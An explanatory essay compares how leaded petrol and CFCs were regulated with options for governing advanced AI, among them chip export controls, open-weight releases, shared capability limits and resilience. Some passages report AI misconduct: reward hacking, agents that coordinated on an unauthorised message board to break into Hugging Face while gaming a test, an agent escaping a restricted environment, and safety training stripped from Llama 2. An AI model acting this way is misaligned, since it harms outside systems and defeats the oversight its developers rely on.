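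For the next four decades, most of the research came from Robert Kehoe, a doctor whose laboratory in Cincinnati relied on money from Ethyl, GM and DuPont. Kehoe found lead in people who had little contact with cars, including Mexican villagers, and concluded that the body naturally contained some lead and could cope with it. But the villagers ate from lead-glazed pottery. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson estimated that Americans carried roughly a hundred times the natural amount of lead. By the early 1970s American refiners were adding more than 200,000 tonnes of lead to petrol a year.

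The harm was hard to see because low doses of lead mainly affect how children's brains develop. Suppose lead lowers each exposed child's IQ by three points. Scores vary so much (the standard deviation is 15) that a study would need about 390 exposed and 390 unexposed children to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. By the 1960s it would have been hard to find any unexposed children. The 1925 committee had looked for signs of illness in a few hundred adults.

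Leaded petrol began to decline when car makers' interests changed. GM and Standard Oil sold Ethyl, their lead additive company, in 1962. Lead ruins catalytic converters, which American manufacturers fitted to most cars from 1975 to meet new limits on other pollutants. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had also ordered cuts in petrol's lead content on health grounds, and between 1976 and 1980 the average American's blood lead fell by 37 per cent. Producers kept selling the additive abroad. In 2010 one of them, Innospec, pleaded guilty to bribing officials in Iraq and Indonesia to keep buying it. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021, but many small aircraft still use leaded fuel.

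### What made the difference?

Concentrated production can't explain why CFCs came under control so much faster than leaded petrol. Ethyl was the only American seller of the lead additive for more than twenty years, so a single order could have stopped it. But concentration also makes it easier to organise opposition to regulation. A few companies received all the profit from leaded petrol and could afford a laboratory to defend it. The petrol harmed millions of children, and most of their parents didn't know.

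Substitutes existed in both cases, but producers are more likely to accept a substitute if they can profit from it. GM's researchers knew that ethanol prevented knocking, but petrol needed perhaps 10 to 20 per cent ethanol, compared with about one part in 1,260 of the lead additive. GM also couldn't patent ethanol, and oil companies had little interest in selling a rival fuel. DuPont, which made both the lead additive and CFCs, is the best evidence that profit matters. It joined Ethyl in suing to overturn the EPA's cuts to lead in the 1970s, but in the late 1980s it supported worldwide limits on CFCs, whose replacements it expected to sell.

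Still, producers' interests and the cost of substitutes partly depend on the law. DuPont stopped looking for CFC substitutes when it expected no further regulation and resumed when it expected more. Any explanation of the Montreal Protocol based on the availability of substitutes therefore has to include the threat of regulation, which helped make them available.

The burden of proof mattered too. Suppose that a chemical does harm *H* with probability *p*, and switching to something else costs *C*. A ban is worthwhile on average if

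*p* > *C*/*H*.

If a harm would be ten times the cost of preventing it, a 10 per cent chance of that harm is enough to justify acting. In 1985 the EPA estimated that the benefits of removing most of the remaining lead from petrol were about three times the cost, or more than ten times if lead also raised adults' blood pressure. Kehoe's side had in effect asked for near-certainty, however large the harm was relative to the cost. In 1976 a federal court upheld the EPA's cuts by five votes to four, ruling that the agency could act on a significant risk without proof of actual harm. Congress gave the agency similar power over threats to the ozone layer in 1977, and governments acted at Montreal before anyone had established what caused the ozone hole.

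Acting on weaker evidence means restricting some harmless products, though Hansen and Tickner found few clear examples of this. Acting on weaker evidence would also have done little good in 1930, because nobody suspected that CFCs were harmful.

The comparison is imperfect because the decisive arguments took place some sixty years apart. In 1925 the Surgeon General could call a conference on leaded petrol but had no legal power to ban it. By the time the United States restricted both chemicals, between 1973 and 1996, it had an environmental agency and a public that cared about pollution. Those changes may explain the restrictions as much as substitutes or producers' interests do.

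## Does advanced AI meet the two conditions?

The industry that supplies advanced AI is even more concentrated than the one that made CFCs. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of the best AI chips, and Nvidia, in the United States, designs most of them. Governments that can influence just these three firms have a way to control the supply. But a finished AI model is a file, and people can copy it as easily as they copied PGP.

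### What it takes to train a leading model

A language model learns by predicting the next fragment of a text, comparing its guess with the real one, and slightly adjusting billions of internal numbers called weights or parameters. Engineers estimate the arithmetic with a rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × fragments of text.

Meta trained Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion parameters released in July 2024, on about 15.6 trillion fragments of text. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations. One Nvidia H100 chip, doing perhaps 400 trillion useful operations a second, would need about 3,000 years, so Meta used up to 16,000 of them at once. With cooling and other equipment, that many chips draw roughly 20 megawatts, as much as a small town. Leading companies have since moved to far larger sites. OpenAI's data centre at Abilene, Texas, was planned for about 1.2 gigawatts, more than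 a typical nuclear reactor produces.

Chip factories are even harder to build than data centres. The essay *Slowing Moore's Law* identified them as a weak point in the progress of computing well before anyone trained a model like Llama. It counts 20 companies that could make older 130-nanometre chips, but only five that could make chips at 22 or 20 nanometres. It puts the cost of one planned TSMC factory at $26 billion in 2015 dollars, roughly what the whole Manhattan Project cost after adjusting for inflation. The essay argues that regulating such factories wouldn't simply drive production into small workshops, because making chips in small batches is so expensive that the move would also slow progress. It also says slower hardware would favour kinds of AI that depend more on clever algorithms.

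### Detecting, counting and refusing chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) is now the standard case for governing AI through compute, the processing power that trains and runs models. Few firms make the chips, sellers can refuse to supply them, outsiders can detect large clusters of them, and officials can measure their computing power. Sastry and colleagues say that restricting access to data, algorithms or trained models is much harder.

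Large clusters have been easy to detect. In 2025 an environmental group photographed 35 gas turbines from the air at a Memphis data centre owned by Elon Musk's xAI, which had applied for a permit for 15. But a photograph doesn't show what the chips are computing. The same data centre can train a new model one week and answer customers' questions the next, so AI poses the same problem as military drones that look like civilian ones.

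Officials can also count chips and calculate the most computation those chips could perform in a month. This tells them less than counting uranium does, because the computation needed for a given AI ability keeps falling, while the uranium needed for a bomb changes little.

The supply of advanced chips and the machines that make them is still highly concentrated. The Dutch government has not let ASML sell its most advanced machines to China, so Chinese chipmakers have to use older ones. But a dominant supplier also has the money to fight the rules, as Ethyl did over leaded petrol. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, publicly called American export controls a failure in May 2025.

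### Export controls and smuggling

The United States began restricting sales of the best AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips that fell just within the limits, and officials tightened the limits a year later. Policy became less consistent in 2025, when the Trump administration required licences in April for the H20, a chip Nvidia had made for the Chinese market, and then let sales resume that summer.

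Smugglers have supplied China with some of the chips that Nvidia was barred from selling there. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist (2025), writing for the Center for a New American Security, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That would be enough for several large clusters, though the chips presumably went to many different buyers. Chips are hard for customs officers to detect because they are small, look much alike and, unlike nuclear material, give off no radiation. In December 2025 American prosecutors described a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, in which workers replaced the labels with those of a made-up company. On the same day President Trump said that Nvidia could sell one of the models involved, the H200, to approved Chinese customers if the US government got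 a quarter of the revenue.

It is hard to tell how much the export controls on advanced chips achieved, because nobody knows how far behind Chinese companies would be if they could have bought any chips they wanted. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that its problem was the chip ban and had never been money. Chip smuggling also suggests that the controls made chips hard to get, just as the theft of centrifuge designs suggested that nuclear controls made centrifuge technology hard to get. But Chinese companies make several of the best open-weight models and are only months behind the leading companies.

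### When fewer chips will do

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated from models released between 2012 and 2023 that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. California's 2025 law on advanced AI applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Running at 400 trillion operations a second each, 30,000 H100 chips would reach that threshold in about 96 days. If the trend continued, a developer could match the resulting model's performance five years later with far less compute.

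| Time for the compute needed to halve | Fall per year | Operations needed after five years | H100 chips needed for a 96-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8-fold | 5 × 10^24 | 1,500 |
| 8 months (central estimate) | 2.8-fold | 6 × 10^23 | 170 |
| 5 months | 5.3-fold | 2 × 10^22 | 7 |

In the middle case, a model that once needed a large data centre would need a room of about twenty servers. Newer chips would reduce the number further. Ho and others later compared models by their test scores in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and found a somewhat faster rate.

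In December 2024, for example, DeepSeek released V3, a model that did about as well as Llama 3.1 on most published tests but took less than a tenth of the operations to train. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 of the weaker chips that Nvidia had designed to satisfy the 2022 export rules.

The trend may not help small developers as much as the table implies. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce the gains and found that most of them depended on scale. The newer designs saved a lot of compute in large models but much less in small ones. If that is right, someone with 170 chips would have to wait more than five years.

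Efficiency gains also help whoever has the most chips. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown (2023) pointed out that the same discovery that lets newcomers match older models also lets leaders build more capable ones. Compute controls can therefore keep newcomers from matching the best models for a long time, but they do little to keep them from abilities that were new five years ago. If a danger appears at a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help design a pathogen, chip controls only delay when newcomers reach that level.

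Developers can shorten that delay by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) trained an open-weight Chinese model on 1,000 questions with worked answers from one of Google's models. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, and the resulting model beat an early OpenAI reasoning model on competition mathematics. The method depends on others having already paid to develop the two models involved. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges. A company can close such accounts, but anyone who buys access to its model still receives answers that could be used to train another.

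### More computing after the first stage

The formula for training compute covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from text. Developers now also use a great deal of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes a shift toward reinforcement learning after bigger pretraining runs stalled, and credits it with dramatic improvements in mathematics and software work. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but capability scores of 127 and 149, so a regulator who looked only at pretraining would have missed most of the difference.

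This change makes it harder to draw a threshold, but chips still matter. Reinforcement learning is inefficient because a model may have to write thousands of words before it gets feedback on its answer. Models also do better on hard problems when they work for longer, which uses more computing power. Someone who steals a model but has only a few servers can run only a few copies of it. So governments that have lost control of a dangerous model's file might still be able to limit the scale on which people use it.

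### Weights that anyone can download

An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has "released for anyone to download and run" (Lambert, 2026, *Open Language Models*). Estimates of how far these models trail the best closed ones depend on the test.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a single index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, up from 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, puts the average lag since January at four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the lag at 4.4 months, based on the length of the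 tasks that models can complete.

| Comparison | How far open-weight models trail |
|---|---|
| Raschka, best open-weight model | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, average for 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla, length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Barry, hacking ability | 6–7 months |
| Public tests | 4–6 months |
| Private tests | 8–10 months |

The hacking figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The last two rows come from *How far behind are open models?*, which used 17 tests and found a much larger gap on those whose questions aren't public. Developers can train towards a public test, even without meaning to, so the shorter lags probably understate how far behind open-weight models are. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. A government estimating how long it has between the first dangerous model and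 the first downloadable one should count from the private model, but outsiders usually don't know when that was.

Nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them. In 2023, Meta gave the first Llama model only to approved researchers, but somebody posted the files publicly about a week later. Meta asked websites to take them down, but copies kept circulating. Someone with a copy can also remove the model's safeguards. Pranav Gade and colleagues (2023) stripped the safety training from a version of Llama 2 for less than $200.

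Large models need more than a home computer. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes, which fits on one server with eight 80-gigabyte chips. Such a server is expensive to buy but easy to rent by the hour. A law could require cloud companies to check what their customers run, but it wouldn't cover people who run models on their own servers.

A government could still forbid companies to publish new weights. According to Mozilla, Washington "debated a ban and declined it" in the summer of 2026. An American ban would now do little about Chinese models, which include the best open-weight model. It might slow that model's successors if Chinese progress comes partly from distilling American models, but only if American companies also kept their best models from the public.

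### What did people foresee?

Warnings about AI are much older than the chips it runs on. The mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote in *Science* in 1960 that a machine might carry out its instructions too fast for anyone to intervene, so people should make sure they had given it the purpose they really wanted. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any human could design still better machines, in what he called an "intelligence explosion". He thought such a machine would probably use artificial neural networks, which today's AI companies do build. But he also thought one would more likely than not exist before 2000.

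These warnings were too general to count as strict foresight. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, came closer. It described "reward hacking", in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. For example, a cleaning robot that gets points for seeing no mess might switch off its camera. The paper appeared six years before ChatGPT brought language models to the public. Amodei now runs one of the companies that build them.

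In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents (models that can act on computers by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had been exchanging messages on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test was scored. The mechanism is close to the one in the 2016 paper, but the paper's examples involved single systems, such as one robot in one room. OpenAI has since cited the incident as a reason to consider risks that don't begin with a malicious person.

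Some specific warnings were also wrong, or at least premature. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its model GPT-2 because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. OpenAI released the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 was weak by today's standards, so the episode is little evidence about later models, but it did make the next warning easier to dismiss.

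People have been worst at predicting when AI abilities would arrive. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched its reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all of its puzzle-like environments and the best AI models scored below 1 per cent. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and 70.3 per cent with the standard one. A high score on puzzles doesn't make a model dangerous, but eight months is less time than most governments need to write a regulation. The gap of almost 30 points between the two setups also means that even a careful tester can badly underestimate what a model can do.

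### The evidence dilemma

AI can improve suddenly, so governments may have to decide how to handle a risk before they have good evidence of it. The *International AI Safety Report*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs and about 30 countries support, calls this the "evidence dilemma". Rules that governments impose early may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for proof, the harm may occur before any rules are in place.

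The evidence dilemma resembles Collingridge's dilemma, but the causes differ. Collingridge worried about how hard it becomes to change a technology once society depends on it. The evidence dilemma would remain even if change were easy, because what people learn about one model may not apply to the next. For instance, the trial of AI help for novices in biology tested models that were well out of date by the time the results appeared.

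The report discusses trigger-based rules, in which a developer or government decides in advance how it will respond if a test shows that an AI system has a certain ability. This saves the months people would otherwise spend arguing about the response. It works only if the test is the right one and the result is clear enough that a company losing money from it can't plausibly dispute it.

The companies also have evidence that outsiders lack. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR had unusually good access and could publish its overall conclusions. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is a reasonable concern, and drug companies had the same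 one about inspectors in 2001. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure too, so full access wouldn't have settled everything.

Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. If AI shortens the time between models, governments will have less time to study each one.

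In September Anthropic proposed that companies regularly publish three kinds of figures: how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own figures and a plan for outside evaluators to monitor them. Compute allocation is probably the easiest for outsiders to check, because they can start from a count of chips.

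### A shared limit on capability

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman argued that the rules have to be shared because careful companies would otherwise fall behind. OpenAI said that it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a restricted training environment, and that the pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage.

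The measure they suggested is perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports. It measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. If the model gives the fragments that actually come next probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*ₙ, then

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*, and perplexity = e^loss.

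A model that always gives the right fragment of text a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. Better models have lower scores, so a limit on capability would set a minimum score. Perplexity is still informative, unlike many older tests on which the best models now get nearly everything right.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and welcomed work on shared measures, but saw drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so it doesn't measure what a model gains at that stage. According to Lorica, Anthropic warned that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, and that they could use the wait to find better ways to train. Relying more on reinforcement learning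 would be risky, because that stage rewards a model for getting results by whatever method works. The gap between GPT-4o and o3 suggests how much room a limit would leave. It is 22 points on Epoch AI's index, nearly three times the average gap between open-weight and closed models.

Another approach is to ration the compute that companies use to make models more capable. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) tried to define which work would count. A company under pressure will relabel its work, so they would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up progress. The simplest rule would count everything an AI company does, but they prefer a more complicated one that lets companies use the rest of their chips for safety research and for giving outsiders access. They treat work that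 needs little compute as negligible, which could be a mistake if such work produces an idea that saves a great deal of compute. Still, companies usually have to test such an idea at scale before they can rely on it, and the test would count.

None of this has much force yet. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. It helps that only a small number of companies would need to agree. But a limit that only American companies kept would start to lose its effect once others caught up, and by Raschka's measure the best open-weight developer is about three months behind. The lag might grow if the leaders stopped releasing models for others to learn from, but relying on that would be risky because the others also have their own researchers and chips.

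### Where would a ban draw the line?

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September 2026 with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could get up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill but that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

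Nobody agrees on what superintelligence is, so the bill has a definition problem that the treaty on nuclear weapons largely avoids. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, gives two definitions. One covers AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The other covers AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Today's best models arguably meet the second definition already, since they write software, solve open problems in mathematics and answer practical virology questions better than most experts.

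The bill also bans any system with a single "precursor" trait, defined as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. One such trait is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, points out that the sponsors said in their press release that today's models can already automate such research. On that reading, the bill would outlaw models that people use every day. It forbids possession as well as development, so it could also apply to anyone who had downloaded a powerful enough open-weight model. Police would have as much trouble finding those copies as customs officers had finding copies of PGP.

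The sponsors might reply that the bill is meant to catch today's leading models. When they announced it, they cited recent hackings by "rogue" models, according to Slashdot's *Bernie Sanders Proposes Artificial Superintelligence Ban Amid Rogue AI Hackings* (2026), and a pause that exempted every existing system would do little about those. But a prison sentence requires a clearer definition of what is banned than a pause does. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, supports a new agency and could accept a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, but he opposes a permanent ban by one country alone (*The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, 2026).

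AI regulators have no number like uranium enrichment, which inspectors can measure and which is closely related to the danger. They have to choose between numbers they can check, such as computing operations or perplexity, and descriptions of what they fear. The numbers miss reinforcement learning and become outdated as training gets more efficient. The descriptions leave companies and courts arguing about words like "broad" and "greatly". A workable law would probably use a number to decide which models officials examine, then let them judge each model on what it can do. That would give officials wide discretion, and they would need experts whom the AI companies also want to hire.

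### Resilience instead of restriction

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against restricting access to powerful AI. They expect attempts to keep it in a few hands to fail eventually, because training costs keep falling and too many people know how to build it. Until then, they say, such attempts would concentrate power in a few companies and leave everyone else unprepared when the controls failed. They would rather make society resilient by strengthening defences at the point where an attack does its damage.

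Their example is phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into giving up passwords. A fraudulent email may have the same text as a marketing email, so a model can't easily distinguish them. An email provider can see the sender, the links and thousands of similar messages, so it is much better placed to stop the attack. Unlike a limit on the best models, its filter also works against emails written with open-weight models.

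Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to change the world slowly, because businesses and institutions take years to adopt new technology even after it works. The jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores doesn't contradict this, since the scores measure what models can do, not how widely people use them. The Hugging Face break-in is harder to fit into their account, because the agents did their damage from inside a test, without needing to be widely adopted first.

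Resilience also has support within the AI industry. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks* reports that OpenAI called for an "AI resilience ecosystem" in a November 2025 post, with cybersecurity and building codes as models. AI companies have an interest in this idea because it puts much of the work on other people. Particle.news' *OpenAI Warns of 'Potentially Catastrophic' Superintelligence Risk, Outlines Safety Push* reports that, in the same post, OpenAI said the cost of a given level of intelligence had been falling about 40-fold a year. This is the cost of using models, not training them. At that rate, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost $25 in a year and less than a dollar in two, which would help attackers as much as defenders.

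The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that some defences are too slow. When software companies publish code to fix a flaw, the code reveals where the flaw was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 studied fixes to the Firefox browser that were public but hadn't yet reached users. It turned them into working attacks on six releases, at costs of around $1,000. Firefox's developers can respond by shipping fixes faster, but hospitals that run twenty-year-old equipment often can't fix flaws that quickly, and the human immune system can't be updated like software.

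Restriction can give slow defences more time. If open-weight models reach a dangerous hacking ability six and a half months after closed ones, a defence that takes one month to build is ready in time. A defence that takes a year leaves people exposed for five and a half months, and rules that delayed the open-weight models by another six months would remove that exposure. If the defence takes ten years, the same rules would only shorten the exposure from about nine and a half years to nine. A temporary restriction therefore helps most when a defence is nearly ready, and only if somebody is building it in the meantime. For the dangers with the slowest defences, such as engineered pathogens, a delay of a few months achieves little, and screening DNA orders would probably do more.
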